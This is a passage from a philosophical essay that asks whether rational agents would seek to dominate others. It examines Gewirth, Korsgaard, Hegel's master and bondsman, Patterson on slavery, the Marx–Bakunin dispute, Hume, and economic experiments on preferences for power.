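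The first of these judgments is hard to reject, but it is only advice to Conrad about his own interests. The advice might extend to keeping the door clear, which he already pays guards to do, but it doesn't give other people a reason to cooperate. Similarly, a goalkeeper who wants to win ought to save the penalty, and he can save it only if the striker shoots within his reach, but this gives the striker no reason to shoot there.

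Beyleveld conceded that Williams had refuted the argument he described, but denied that it was Gewirth's. According to Beyleveld, Gewirth's argument starts from a principle that Albert, Beyleveld's imaginary agent, cannot reject if he understands what acting for a purpose is: he ought either to secure the means his purpose needs or to give the purpose up. This principle does not depend on what Albert happens to want. Since all his purposes need freedom and well-being, he ought to defend these for as long as he wants to go on acting. A second agent, Brenda, ought to defend hers, and in each case being an agent is sufficient reason. He concluded that they have the *same* reason, and that Albert must therefore recognise Brenda's will as the authority over her own person.

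Albert and Brenda have the "same" reason only in the sense that their reasons are parallel. Albert ought to defend his own freedom because he is an agent, and Brenda ought to defend hers because she is one. Parallel reasons can set people against each other, as Clara's and Hugo's reasons for wanting the single dose of medicine did. Beyleveld recognised that parallel reasons would not be enough. He argued that these reasons are more than parallel because Albert cannot think of himself as an agent without thinking of himself as one agent among others. That seems true, but Albert can know that he is one agent among others without giving every other agent a veto over what he does.

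Beyleveld had another reply to the suggestion that an agent might make no rule. He argued that an agent must oppose interference he has not agreed to, so he cannot consistently think it neither permissible nor impermissible, because that would leave him free not to oppose it. But if no rule covers Tom's conduct, it does not follow that Conrad may be indifferent to it. He must still resist out of prudence, just as the man must resist the tiger.

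Gewirth's defenders have a better answer to another of Williams's objections, that if needing something gave me a right to it, I could equally claim a right to the success of all my particular projects. Conrad can give up the quarry and take up fishing, but he cannot give up every purpose and still be an agent, so he needs freedom whatever he pursues, whereas he needs quarrymen only for the quarry. *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (2024) offers another reason to distinguish these needs, namely that prudence requires an agent to identify with the role of an agent in general. Williams would presumably resist this too, since he wrote that what a particular person should reasonably do, however powerful he is, differs from what he would do "if he were a rational agent and no more".

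### Whether reasons are public

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard accepted much of Williams's objection but disputed its basis, the idea that reasons are private. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she agreed that consistency can make me admit that your humanity gives *you* reasons, just as mine gives reasons to me. If reasons were private, I could admit this and remain unmoved. To argue that they are not, she drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only he could understand, because words need standards of correct use that do not depend on one person's say-so. Korsgaard thought that reasons are like meanings in this respect, and that people share their force.

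Korsgaard pointed to the way people ordinarily deliberate together. Suppose a student and a teacher are looking for a time to meet, and the student says he has a class at the hour the teacher suggests. The teacher treats this as a reason for both of them to find another time, not as a fact about the student's private motives. Korsgaard also considered a case in which someone you are tormenting asks how you would like it if he did the same to you. You realise that you would think he had a reason to stop, so you have to acknowledge that he has given you a reason to stop.

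Both examples are persuasive about people who are already willing to reason together, but it is less clear that they apply to everyone who understands another person's reasons. Two bidders at an auction may each understand why the other wants the house without having any reason to stop bidding. Conrad has to understand his labourers' reasons well to know where to post the guards. If reasons are public only in the sense that others can understand them, a capable master can use that understanding to maintain his control. Korsgaard needs the stronger claim, which Conrad disputes, that understanding Tom's reason to be free gives Conrad some reason to free him.

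### Whether one has to be an agent of that kind

Korsgaard might reply that Conrad is then not fully an agent. Her approach is called constitutivism, the attempt to derive what we have reason to do from what makes something an agent or an action. David Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, objected that this leaves open why anyone should care about being an agent. The rules of chess are part of what makes a game chess, but a person who doesn't care whether he is playing chess has no reason to follow them. Similarly, if agency requires respect for others, someone might be content to be a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without the features that are supposed to create that requirement.

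The usual reply is that agency is not optional in the way that chess is, and that it would be self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, accepted this but pointed out that it does not cover shmagents who are considering whether to become agents. A different reply, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, is that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody had a reason to be an agent, since someone may be an agent without having a reason to be one.

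The argument's force against Conrad depends largely on how "agent" is defined. On Gewirth's definition, Conrad is an agent because he acts voluntarily for purposes. He could opt out only by ceasing to act at all, so he gains little by asking Enoch's question. But a being can be an agent in this thin sense without claiming rights, which is the problem with the fourth step. The step becomes easy if the definition also requires an agent to treat other people's reasons as binding on him. Conrad can then ask why he should want to be that sort of agent, when he already runs the quarry perfectly well without being one.

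### From inconsistency to motive

If somebody repaired the fourth step, it would be inconsistent for Conrad to enslave his labourers, whatever he gained by it. This would strongly support the modest version of the reason thesis, that rational agents never have *sufficient* reason to seek domination, at least where dominating people means interfering with them.

Anna's daughter would be a harder case, since she has never interfered with anyone's water. The formula of humanity also applies more clearly to how people treat one another than to powers they leave unused. A follower of Gewirth could argue that people cannot plan a harvest if someone may close the sluice at any moment, so all agents need *secure* freedom. The right would then apply to having such power as well as to using it.

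The desire thesis needs something more, because Conrad might accept that he is being inconsistent and still want to be master. Gewirth himself wrote that other agents can understand and respect a prudential claim of right, but that this does not ensure they will comply with it. Williams thought the gap between reflection and motive was deeper in action than in belief. If I ask whether strontium is a metal, I am asking what anyone should think, so it is a problem for me if other people's well-founded beliefs conflict with mine. But when I ask what to do, I am asking what *I* shall do, and the person who stands back to consider his desires is still the person who has them. In Williams's view, he does not "acquire the motivations of justice" just by standing back.

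Kant believed that awareness of the moral law could by itself move a person to act. He did not think it would remove a person's other inclinations, so his theory fits the "ineffective" half of Berlin's formula better than the "absent" half. The licensing officer who resists his impulse because he sees that he ought to does what Kant thought reason requires. David Hume held that reason alone sets no ends, so he would have expected the officer to need some further desire before he processed the form.

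## The arguments that domination comes from failed recognition or from class

The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel (1770–1831) thought that people fight for mastery to make others acknowledge them as free, but that mastery cannot give them this. His argument bears on Conrad's wish to be master as well as his consistency. Karl Marx (1818–83) and Friedrich Engels (1820–95) thought that domination came from the division of society into classes, and expected it to end when classes did. Berlin listed these as the other two explanations and cures beside Spinoza's.

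### Hegel's master and bondsman

Hegel set out the argument in *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807) and more briefly in his *Encyclopaedia of the Philosophical Sciences* (1830). It starts from appetite. A man who eats an apple shows that it was there for his use, but then the apple is gone, and he is soon hungry again. Other people can give him something more lasting by recognising him, which means acknowledging him as a free agent whose will counts. Hegel held that nobody can be sure of his own freedom without this recognition, and that nobody can produce it alone, because action from one side only "would be useless".

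When two people first meet, each is certain of himself, but neither has any proof that the other sees him as more than an object. Each tries to prove that he is free by showing that he does not cling to life, so they fight, each risking his own life and threatening the other's. If one of them dies, the survivor has nobody to recognise him. The fight settles something only if one of them chooses life over recognition and submits. He becomes the bondsman, who works on things, and the winner becomes the master, who enjoys them.

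The master seems to have what he fought for, but Hegel called the recognition he gets "one-sided and unequal". The argument can be put as follows:

1. Each person wants to be certain that he is a free and independent being.
2. He can become certain only if someone else recognises him as one.
3. Recognition can make him certain only if it comes from someone he regards as free.
4. A master does not regard his bondsman as free.
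5. The bondsman's recognition therefore cannot give the master what he fought for.
6. Two people can both get it only if each recognises the other as free.

There are two reasons to think that recognition has to come from a free person. Suppose Conrad reads his poems to his labourers. First, they applaud because the guards are watching, so he cannot learn anything about the poems from their applause, and adding guards would not help. Second, Conrad thinks a labourer's taste is worthless. One labourer, Tom, does like the poems, but his opinion cannot reassure Conrad even when it is sincere.

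Hegel argues that the master has chosen a bad means to his own end. Even a purely instrumental conception of rationality allows this criticism, because it does not require the master to care about anyone else or to accept that other people's reasons bind him. If the argument works, people who seek power for the sake of recognition will stop wanting it once they understand what it gets them.

Hegel thought the way out of domination begins with the bondsman. The bondsman has feared for his whole existence, and in serving the master he learns to control his appetites. He also makes lasting things and recognises his own thought in them, so he discovers a "mind of his own" in work that seemed to belong to someone else. The process ends in mutual recognition, in which each person knows that another free person recognises him, and knows it because he recognises the other in turn.

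In the *Encyclopaedia*, Hegel confined the life-and-death struggle for recognition to the state of nature. He thought modern citizens no longer had to fight for it, because the law in a state already treats a man as a free person and he draws his honour from his post or trade. On this view, the licensing officer who makes applicants grovel already has a respectable source of honour in his job. Their grovelling adds only what Hegel called "worthless honour", an outward show of recognition without the substance.

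Scholars disagree about how much of this, if any, concerns society. According to a post on Cambridge University Press's blog, the German word for the bondsman's condition does not necessarily mean slavery, although he has no rights and no contract with his master. Some interpreters take master and bondsman to be two sides of one mind, such as reason and the "inferior" faculties. But an argument about a single mind would not help the rationalists Berlin described, who needed to explain why one person wants to rule another.

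### Recognition from other free people

In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), a comparative study of slaveholding societies, the sociologist Orlando Patterson rejected the idea that slavery left the master in an impasse. Masters could get recognition from other free people, and usually did. Almost all large slaveholding societies had many free people who owned no slaves, and they were usually the majority. The poorest of them took pride in not being slaves. By sharing in the honour of the free, they confirmed that the masters had the most of it.

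This shows that Hegel's argument is missing a premise. The argument establishes at most that a master cannot get satisfactory recognition *from his bondsman*, so mastery fails only if the master has nobody else to turn to. That is true when there are just two people in the world, but a third person who is free makes it false. Conrad can read his poems to the owners of the neighbouring quarries, whose taste he respects and whom he cannot punish.

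Owning slaves could even help a master win this kind of recognition. Patterson reports that nothing did more for a Roman master's reputation among his peers than a large retinue of slaves. In nineteenth-century Zanzibar, the Arab elite defined itself by *heshima*, or respect, which required prosperity, a good family, an aristocratic manner and many slaves. European visitors thought the planters lazy because the visitors did not understand that owning slaves brought prestige as well as profit. A master in such a society who owned slaves to gain recognition was not mistaken about how to get it.

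Patterson found exceptions in the British Caribbean and the Banda Islands, in what is now Indonesia, where something close to Hegel's crisis did occur. Almost all free people there were masters, so the masters had hardly anyone but one another and their slaves to honour them. Some planters gave up all claim to honour and indulged their appetites. Others made their fortunes and went back to Europe, where free people could admire their wealth. Patterson thought this largely explained why so many successful planters were absentees.

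The Caribbean case supports Hegel's view that people get little satisfaction from the esteem of those they despise, but it counts against his view that mutual recognition follows. Mutual recognition was one remedy for the planters' problem, but they found two others that kept the slaves enslaved.

Patterson thought Hegel was right about the slaves. He found no evidence that any group of slaves ever accepted their masters' view of them, and he argued that slavery made people want dignity more intensely. But in most slaveholding societies, masters used this desire to their advantage, because the promise of eventual freedom could motivate a slave better than a whip could. So the desire for recognition, which in Hegel's account leads beyond slavery, also helped to sustain it.

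Sara-Maria Sorentino reports in *The Sociogeny of Social Death* that the historians Joseph Miller and Vincent Brown both object that Patterson's model of slavery is too static, and that Miller complains it contains little real history. This is a good reason to be careful with Patterson's universal claims, including his claim about what slaves never came to believe. But his objection to Hegel requires only that many masters enjoyed the respect of other free people, which can be true even if slavery was structured differently in different places.

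The essay *How Would Hegel's Phenomenology of Spirit Be Relevant Today?* defends Hegel differently, by arguing that the chapter neither contains history nor relies on it. At that point in the book, Hegel uses only the concepts of desire and life. He has not yet introduced laws, customs or communities, so facts about the free population of slave societies do not bear on his argument. This reading may well be right, but it makes the chapter much less useful to a defender of the no-domination assumption. That assumption is about a society, where there are always third parties. If Hegel's argument holds only without third parties, it does not show that a master in a society would be frustrated.

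### Masters who want work

Hegel's argument also assumes that the master wants recognition. Suppose Conrad burns his poems and admits he only ever wanted stone. His labourers cut it, he sells it, and their opinion of him doesn't affect the price. Hegel himself wrote that the master enjoys things "without reserve" because the bondsman deals with whatever is difficult about them. If that enjoyment was the master's aim, he has achieved it. Similarly, Anna's wish to control the sluice had nothing to do with her neighbours' opinion of her.

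A Hegelian could answer that everyone wants recognition, including people who also want stone. That is plausible, but the two wants need not conflict, since Conrad can get stone from the quarry and recognition from his family. The Hegelian would have to show that he cannot have both.

Patterson's work on slavery partly supports Hegel. Patterson denied that slaves were workers by nature, and wrote that most slaves in most precapitalist societies were not kept for their labour. Some cost their masters more than they produced. The Roman philosopher Seneca distinguished what a slave does because he must from what he does "not by command but voluntarily", and Patterson took this to show that Roman masters wanted more than obedience. Recognition was therefore a common motive for mastery, and Hegel was right to take it seriously, but it was not the only motive. Slavery could survive well without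 it, as it did under the Caribbean planters who gave up honour and kept their plantations.

### Whether honour based on exclusion is stable

A Hegelian might accept that masters can honour one another but reply that this kind of honour is unstable. In one version of the reply, Conrad's friends respect him only as the owner of a quarry full of labourers. They would stop inviting him if he lost it, so they recognise his position and not his freedom. This is a fair criticism of some friendships. But the quarry owners may also value one another's judgment, keep their promises to one another and settle disputes without force. Each then knows that other free people recognise him, and recognises them in turn. The owners have what Hegel called mutual recognition among themselves, without extending it to Tom.

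Another version of the argument is that such honour makes its holders touchy and reckless. Patterson drew on the historian John Hope Franklin's account of the American South, where a planter would spend lavishly for fear of being thought poor and risk his life to avoid being called a coward. In Patterson's judgment, this exaggerated sense of honour was the major cause of the planters' downfall. But he also noted that in the emirates of nineteenth-century northern Nigeria, the slaveholders' sense of honour helped to perpetuate the system. Whether slaves overthrew their masters depended on the unity of the ruling class and on whether an opportunity arose, and in many cases none did. Besides, a system that will eventually collapse may still suit a master who expects to die before it does.

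The best version of the reply appeals to consistency. Conrad values the other owners' recognition because they can think and choose for themselves. Tom can too, so Conrad has no good reason to dismiss Tom's recognition. A perfectly rational master would not make this mistake, though many actual masters did. Roman families admired the learning of their Greek slave tutors but still denied that the tutors had any honour, and Patterson found that contempt grew with closer contact.

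But correcting the mistake also takes away a premise of Hegel's argument, that Conrad does not regard Tom as a free agent. That premise is false if Conrad sees that Tom is free in every respect except that the guards will not let him leave. The remaining problem is that praise given under guard is unreliable, and Conrad can solve it by asking somebody else. To show that Conrad ought to send the guards home, a Hegelian would have to rely instead on the claim that Tom's freedom gives Conrad a reason to respect it, which Gewirth and Korsgaard were unable to prove to him.

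If Conrad frees Tom anyway, they might still not recognise each other as equals. Frantz Fanon, the Martinican psychiatrist and critic of colonialism, complained that the master had set the black man free without a fight. He quoted Hegel's remark that someone who has never staked his life may be recognised as a person but not as an independent self-consciousness. If Fanon was right, a master who is persuaded by Hegel's argument cannot repair the failed recognition by himself, because the freedom he grants still looks like his gift.

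### Marx and Engels on the end of political power

Later Marxists often compared Hegel's bondsman with the factory worker. *Master-Slave Dialectics (in the Colonies)* describes a version in which the worker realises that he is the one who produces things. Workers then force the ruling class to recognise their independence through class struggle, which ends in a classless society. Marx did not put it this way himself, as the Cambridge University Press post points out. His own explanation of domination starts with who owns the means of production, such as land, mines and factories.

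In the *Communist Manifesto* (1848), Marx and Engels described political power as "the organised power of one class for oppressing another". In their view, the owners of the means of production live on the work of people who own none, and the state protects this arrangement by force. If the producers came to own the means of production in common, there would be no separate class to oppress, and public power would lose its political character. Engels wrote in *Anti-Dühring* (1878) that the state would then die out, and the administration of things would replace the government of persons. Berlin credited the phrase about administering things to the French social theorist Henri de Saint-Simon.

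This cure does not depend on persuading anyone to be less greedy. Suppose Conrad has freed his labourers and now pays them wages. He would like to pay more, but a rival quarry undersells him, and higher costs would bankrupt him. His labourers put up with low pay and a harsh foreman because they own nothing but their ability to work. Converting Conrad to Kant's formula of humanity would change very little, since a less scrupulous owner would soon take his customers. If the labourers owned all the quarries together, nobody would profit from keeping them poor and obedient. Giving every household in Anna's valley its own well would work the same way.

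Reason still has a role in Marx's argument. In Berlin's account, Marx thought that people had made their own institutions and then mistaken them for forces of nature, believing that no one could alter the laws of supply and demand or the division into rich and poor. They could replace the old institutions only when enough of them reached a stage of society at which they could see through this illusion. Berlin therefore counts Marx among those who thought that understanding sets people free, although for Marx the understanding had to wait for the right social conditions and was inseparable from acting on it.

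If Marx and Engels were right, their argument supports the thesis that people in a well-ordered society would have no instrumental reason to seek power, or at least no economic one. The argument does not cover people who enjoy power for its own sake. It also does not show that ending political power would end domination. If political power means the power of one class over another, a classless society has none by definition. But somebody would still have to decide who gets housing and which quarry closes, and anyone who could make such decisions at will, whatever their title, would dominate the others.

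### Bakunin's prediction and Marx's replies

The Russian anarchist Mikhail Bakunin (1814–76) made this objection while Marx was alive to answer it. Both men belonged to the International Workingmen's Association, a federation of workers' organisations, until its Hague Congress expelled Bakunin in 1872. He wrote *On the International Workingmen's Association and Karl Marx* that year. The two had much in common, and *We Detest All Power*, a biographical account of Bakunin, describes both sides as exaggerating their differences to give workers a clear choice, though it finds real disagreement over reform and the state.

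In *Statism and Anarchy* (1873), Bakunin attacked the plan to organise the workers as a ruling class. Marx copied long extracts from the book into a notebook in 1874 and 1875 and wrote replies between them. A Soviet journal published these notes in 1926, and an English version is titled *Conspectus of Bakunin's Statism and Anarchy*.

Bakunin asked whom the workers would rule once they were the ruling class. He expected their subjects to be the peasants, and the Slavs if the German workers won. Marx answered that the workers would have to use force against the capitalists for as long as capitalists remained, and that the workers' rule would end once its economic causes were gone. He said the new government would have to improve the peasants' lives at once, so that they would accept collective ownership for economic reasons. It must not "hit the peasant over the head" by abolishing his property.

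Bakunin's main prediction was that the workers' own representatives, once in office, would cease to be workers and would look down on ordinary people "from the height of the state". Since they would claim authority from "scientific socialism", he expected rule by a small aristocracy of people who were learned or pretended to be, and who would call their dictatorship temporary. Marx replied that he had used "scientific" only to contrast his socialism with utopian schemes, and that his science was knowledge of a movement the people themselves had made.

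Marx also denied that taking office changes a person's class. He wrote that a worker no more stops being a worker when he becomes a representative than a factory owner stops being a capitalist when he joins the town council. But the factory owner keeps his factory and still lives off its profits. A quarryman who becomes a full-time official stops quarrying and lives on an official's salary, so he gains an interest in keeping the office. The comparison would work better if officials served briefly on a workman's wage and then went back to the quarry.

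Marx's more interesting answer was that elections change their character when their economic basis changes. Without classes, he argued, assigning general functions would be a business matter that "gives no one domination". He pointed Bakunin to the manager of a workers' cooperative factory, a good example of authority without mastery, because such a manager gives the workers orders but still answers to them. But he answers to them because they can vote him out or find jobs elsewhere. If one organisation ran every workplace and chose its own managers, workers could do neither, even though no private person owned anything.

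Bakunin's argument has weaknesses too. He took for granted that a state always involves domination and therefore slavery, whereas Marx used "state" to mean the rule of one class over another, so they were partly arguing about a word. To explain why elected workers would turn on their electors, Bakunin said only that anyone who doubted it "knows nothing of the nature of men". He gave no reason to think that the same would happen under every system of election and recall. Marx was confident that the economic change would be enough, and wrote almost nothing about how to dismiss an official who refused to go.

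### The evidence from communist states

An introductory note to Bakunin's *Marxism, Freedom and the State* claims that "Leninist tyrants across the world" have proved many of his predictions valid. The Soviet Union gives this claim a good deal of support. After the 1917 revolution, the Communist Party took industry out of private hands, and it later forced the peasants into collective farms. It ruled in the workers' name and let nobody else compete for office. It described its power as a stage on the way to a society without a state, but kept that power for about seventy years. Bakunin was less accurate about how learned the rulers would be. They claimed the authority of a scientific doctrine, but most rose through the party's ranks and few were scholars.

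This record is strong evidence that abolishing private ownership of industry does not by itself end domination. The Yugoslav dissident Milovan Djilas, a former senior communist official, argued in *The New Class* (1957) that party officials had become a ruling class because they controlled the property that supposedly belonged to everyone. Marxists can accept this and reply that Marx's claim about classless societies was never tested, because classes had not disappeared. But if controlling property is enough to make a class, then making property common in law does not remove classes, and Marx needed to explain to Bakunin what would stop the controllers from becoming a class. If only ownership makes a class, the Soviet Union had plenty of domination without a capitalist class, and Marx's explanation of domination was at best incomplete.

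The record does not show that Marx's own proposal would have failed. In his notes on Bakunin, he wrote that a radical social revolution required certain economic conditions, including an industrial working class that made up an important part of the population. Most Russians in 1917 were peasants, and the Soviet government later did to them roughly what Marx had warned against. Russia also lacked the self-governing communes with which he said the process begins. East Germany and Czechoslovakia were more industrial, and communist parties ruled them in much the same way, so Russian backwardness is less convincing as the whole explanation. But both regimes depended on Soviet backing, so they are not independent tests. Still, nobody can point to a large industrial society that met Marx's conditions and did without rulers.

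Bakunin's wider claim, that every state means slavery, does not follow from the Soviet record either. We cannot learn from one-party dictatorships what would happen in a state where workers could remove their representatives. Nor have the anarchist federations he preferred ever run a large industrial country long enough for a comparison.

None of these governments consisted of perfectly rational people, so they offer little direct evidence about a society that did. But they show how much an official's reasons can depend on his position. Under Stalin, an official who lost his post might also lose his home, his freedom or his life, so he would have had reason to hold on to power even if he didn't enjoy it. A more rational official in that post would have had the same reason, and might have been better at acting on it.

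## Whether a rational agent can want power for its own sake

Hume argued in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that reason alone could never oppose a desire such as the licensing officer's. His first argument is that reasoning either traces relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects, and neither moves someone who is indifferent to the result. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts. If reason alone cannot start an action, it cannot prevent one either, because holding back a desire would take an opposing impulse, and such an impulse could have produced an action by itself.

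Hume's second argument is that passions can't be contrary to reason because they can't be false. An idea is false when it disagrees with the thing it represents, but he thinks a passion doesn't represent anything. He says a man's anger no more refers to something else than his height does. This is overstated, since people are usually angry with somebody about something. But a desire for mastery still doesn't assert anything, so the officer's desire to run his office can't be false, though his beliefs about the office can be.

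Hume therefore allowed only two ways for a passion to be unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person may choose means that will not achieve his end. Even then, Hume thought the judgment was unreasonable, not the passion. The officer makes neither mistake, since he knows who the applicants are and exactly how to make them grovel. His taste for ruling them does not violate instrumental rationality. His case fits what writers on AI later called the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Gewirth would call him inconsistent, but his argument depends on the step that Conrad rejected.

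### A consistent taste for power

Modern theories of instrumental rationality usually require more than Hume did. He thought a person could knowingly prefer his own lesser good to his greater good without being irrational. Decision theorists commonly require preferences to be complete, meaning the agent can compare any two options, and transitive, meaning that if he prefers A to B and B to C, he also prefers A to C.

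The officer can meet both requirements. Suppose he is choosing between three posts, and he gives a value of 1 to each pound of monthly pay and 50 to each applicant whose case he may decide as he pleases.

| Post | Monthly pay | Applicants at his mercy | Total value to him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | £2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Inspector | £1,900 | 3 | 2,050 |
| Licensing officer | £1,800 | 10 | 2,300 |

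His preferences are complete because every post gets a number, and transitive because the numbers form a single order. He takes the licensing post, which costs him £200 a month compared with the clerk's job, and he would have given up as much as £500. A man who would pay to exchange the first job for the second, the second for the third, and the third for the first could end up where he started with less money. Nobody can exploit the officer this way, because his preferences contain no such cycle.

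The officer counts every applicant he could refuse, whether or not he refuses any. He therefore wants domination in the strict sense, and he might be content never to use his power. Unlike Anna's interest in the sluice, his desire would survive any change in his circumstances.

The desire thesis is therefore false on the instrumental conception of rationality. If reasons come from desires, the reason thesis is also false, even in its modest version. The officer has *sufficient* reason to seek power, since nothing else he cares about outweighs it. A rationalist can reply that nobody who thought well enough would put 50 in the officer's calculation, but this claim about what tastes people would have does not follow from the rules of consistent choice.

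### Power as a basic motive

A taste can be coherent but too rare to matter much to politics. Three writers, however, thought the love of power was among the deepest human motives.

In section 259 of *Beyond Good and Evil* (1886), the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche wrote that life is essentially the overpowering of what is weaker. He mocked people who looked forward to a society without exploitation, comparing this to life without organic functions. Contrary to Berlin's rationalists, he held that exploitation belongs to everything that lives, as a consequence of the will to power, and is not a sign of a corrupt or immature society.

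Nietzsche made an exception that fits the rationalists' view better. People of similar strength and values who belong to one body may treat each other as equals and refrain from injuring each other, as Conrad and the other quarry owners do. But he added that any body that is not dying must do to other bodies what its members refrain from doing to each other. A society that included everyone would have nobody outside it to overpower, and Nietzsche gave no good reason to think that it would decay. He also used "power" so broadly that it covers the growth of any organism, such as a vine spreading over a wall. If people have a drive to power in that sense, it is little evidence that they want to rule one another.

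In *Power* (1938), Bertrand Russell argued that animals are content once they have fed and reproduced, whereas human beings can imagine having more, and their desires for power and glory have no natural limit. Gomez-Martinez and Herz (2025), in *Who wants Power?*, quote his distinction between a politician who enters public life to pass certain measures and one who wants success and adopts whatever programme will bring it. Russell also thought that the love of power varies greatly from person to person, so it cannot be part of what it is to be an agent. But this variation gives little reason to hope for a society without domination, because where offices are open to all, the people who most want power are the most likely to hold them.

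In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946), Hans Morgenthau (1904–80), a German-born scholar of international relations, attacked the rationalist belief that political conflict is a kind of error that knowledge and education would correct. He answered, much as Hume had, that interests and emotions direct reason. He distinguished two sources of conflict. The first is selfish competition for things like food, shelter and money, for which people's needs are limited. The second is the desire for power, which he called the *animus dominandi*. This desire concerns a person's position among others once his survival is secure, and Morgenthau thought it would be satisfied only when nobody was left to subdue.

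This distinction matters more than Morgenthau's claim that the desire for power is unlimited. Abundance could end selfish conflict, as separate wells would in Anna's valley, but it could not satisfy several people who each want to stand above the others. Unlike Spinoza's knowledge of God, which everyone can have equally, mastery cannot be shared, even by people with perfect understanding.

History alone cannot easily show how common the desire is, because power usually brings other benefits. Adam Smith told his students at Glasgow in the 1760s that a democracy of slaveholders would never free its slaves, because the owners loved domination and disliked bargaining with people they thought inferior. But slaveholders also had profits and prestige to protect. Economists have tried to separate these motives in laboratory experiments.

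### Deciding for oneself and deciding for others

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an influential experiment of this kind, which measured the value of being in charge. A "principal" could keep the right to run a project or hand it to an "agent". Whoever held the right chose between two versions of the project, over which the two players' interests could conflict, and decided how much effort to pay for. That effort set the percentage chance of success. The principal named the lowest effort by the agent at which she would hand over the right. At that level, she should be indifferent between keeping the right and giving it up.

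Each choice also amounted to a lottery over sums of money. The experimenters later showed the principal the same two lotteries without mentioning the project or the agent, and asked what certain sum she would accept in place of each. If she cared only about the money, the two sums should have matched. Bartling and colleagues found that principals valued the lottery from giving up control 16.7 per cent more, on average, than the lottery from keeping it, so holding the right must have made up the difference. The result appeared in all ten versions of the game, and the value of control rose with the stakes.

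A defender of the no-domination assumption can accept all of this. The right covered the principal's own earnings as well as the agent's, so she may have kept it only to prevent others from deciding for her. Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not separate this motive from a desire for power over others. *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), a doctoral thesis from Hamburg, found that people who valued decision rights more also had a stronger preference for self-determination and, when they stood to lose money, for freedom from interference. Berlin called self-government positive freedom, and someone who wants it for herself can want everyone else to have it too.

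In *Preferences for Power*, Pikulina and Tergiman (2020) therefore designed a Power Game in which control over another player's earnings gave the decider no control over her own. Player A could either leave herself and player B with $12.30 each or pay a stated price, usually between $0 and $2, to set B's earnings anywhere from $0 to $16.30. A knew what she would earn either way, and B had no decisions to make.

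People might still pay because they wanted B to have a particular sum. To check this, Pikulina and Tergiman added a second stage. If A had paid 50 cents to give B $9, she now had to choose between that result and $12.30 for each of them. She would give up the 50 cents again if she cared about B getting $9, but if she had paid for the power to choose, she would take the equal split, because paying no longer gave her any extra discretion.

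About 28 per cent of the 288 students behaved in this second way and showed no concern for the resulting payments. They gave up over 10 per cent of their potential earnings in the first stage and nothing in the second. Another 8 per cent or so valued both the power and the result, while about 47 per cent simply kept their money. When a charity replaced B, hardly anyone bought power for its own sake, although the range of sums was the same. Almost nobody did so when paying meant that a computer would choose B's earnings at random, either. So these students wanted to settle another person's pay themselves, rather than just to enjoy choosing a number or to make a difference to someone.

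The game also excluded recognition, the motive that Hegel put first. All the students decided as if they were A, and none learned whether they really were, so no B could recognise A as the person who had decided his pay. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) tested this motive by varying what the players knew. Power-holders behaved the same whether or not they were certain of their position, and whether or not their partners knew of it. But a laboratory partner's opinion may matter less to people than the esteem of his peers mattered to a Roman master.

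In Gidseg's version, subjects could spend up to $2 on power. Many bought a wider range than they needed for the sum they then chose, so on a small scale they wanted power they did not use. In another round, they could buy control over their partner's "points", which had no monetary value and only appeared on the screen at the end. Many paid as much for control of the points as for control of money.

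Most of the buyers were not cruel. Gidseg classed 28 per cent of her subjects as benevolent, because they never lowered a partner's earnings when they bought power, and only 10 per cent as malevolent, because they never raised a partner's earnings. Another 37 per cent sometimes raised earnings and sometimes lowered them, and the remaining 24 per cent bought power at most once. Even the benevolent buyers bought discretion over someone who could not object, just as a kind slaveholder has power over people he treats well. So the desire to dominate, in the sense that matters here, is more common than the desire to harm.

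Gomez-Martinez and Herz studied the question outside the university with an online experiment in the United States, Mexico and four European countries. They first looked for two ways of dividing earnings between two strangers that a participant found equally good. They then asked what she would pay to choose between them herself instead of leaving the choice to somebody else. Since she liked both divisions equally, the choice should have been worth nothing to her unless she valued making it. Of the 1,514 people for whom they found two such divisions, 41.4 per cent paid to choose, 18.8 per cent paid to avoid choosing, and 39.8 per cent would pay for neither.

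The study also helps test whether this taste comes from muddled thinking. About two-thirds of these participants made perfectly consistent choices in the first stage. Of this consistent group, 45.5 per cent put no value on choosing, slightly more than among all participants, but the group's average willingness to pay was still clearly above zero, at 43.9 points compared with 49.9 for everyone. People who choose consistently can therefore want power for its own sake in practice as well as in the officer example, though ten consistent choices don't show that someone is perfectly rational.

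Those who paid to choose gave up only 8.2 per cent of their endowment on average, or about 14 pence, which a person might spend out of curiosity. But participants who paid more also tended to view strong leaders who ignore parliament more favourably, and to score higher on social dominance orientation, a questionnaire measure of support for hierarchy between groups. That would be surprising if they had only been curious. The experiments support Russell more than Nietzsche or Morgenthau, because a large minority valued power in itself, but many people did not, and some paid to be rid of it.

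### Rawls and the evil man

The subjects had grown up in actual societies, which may have taught them to enjoy power. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999, first published in 1971), John Rawls asked whether a just society would produce such people. He left the will to dominate out when he derived his principles, so his theory is sometimes mistaken for a claim that rational people lack it.

Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society in an "original position", where a veil of ignorance hides their own wealth, talents and aims from them. In section 80 of *A Theory of Justice*, he explained that the veil also hides "special psychologies", including envy, unusual attitudes to risk, and tendencies to dominate or submit, because principles of justice should not depend on accidents of temperament. He said that a rational individual is not subject to envy, at least within certain limits,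 but he did not say that a tendency to dominate is irrational.

Rawls then asked whether a society based on his principles would produce feelings strong enough to undermine it. If it would, the principles might need changing. His main example was envy. He argued that envy becomes dangerous when people doubt their own worth, when daily life makes their lower position humiliating, and when they see no constructive way to improve it. In sections 81 and 82, he argued that equal citizenship would support everyone's self-respect, so people would care less about their relative position.

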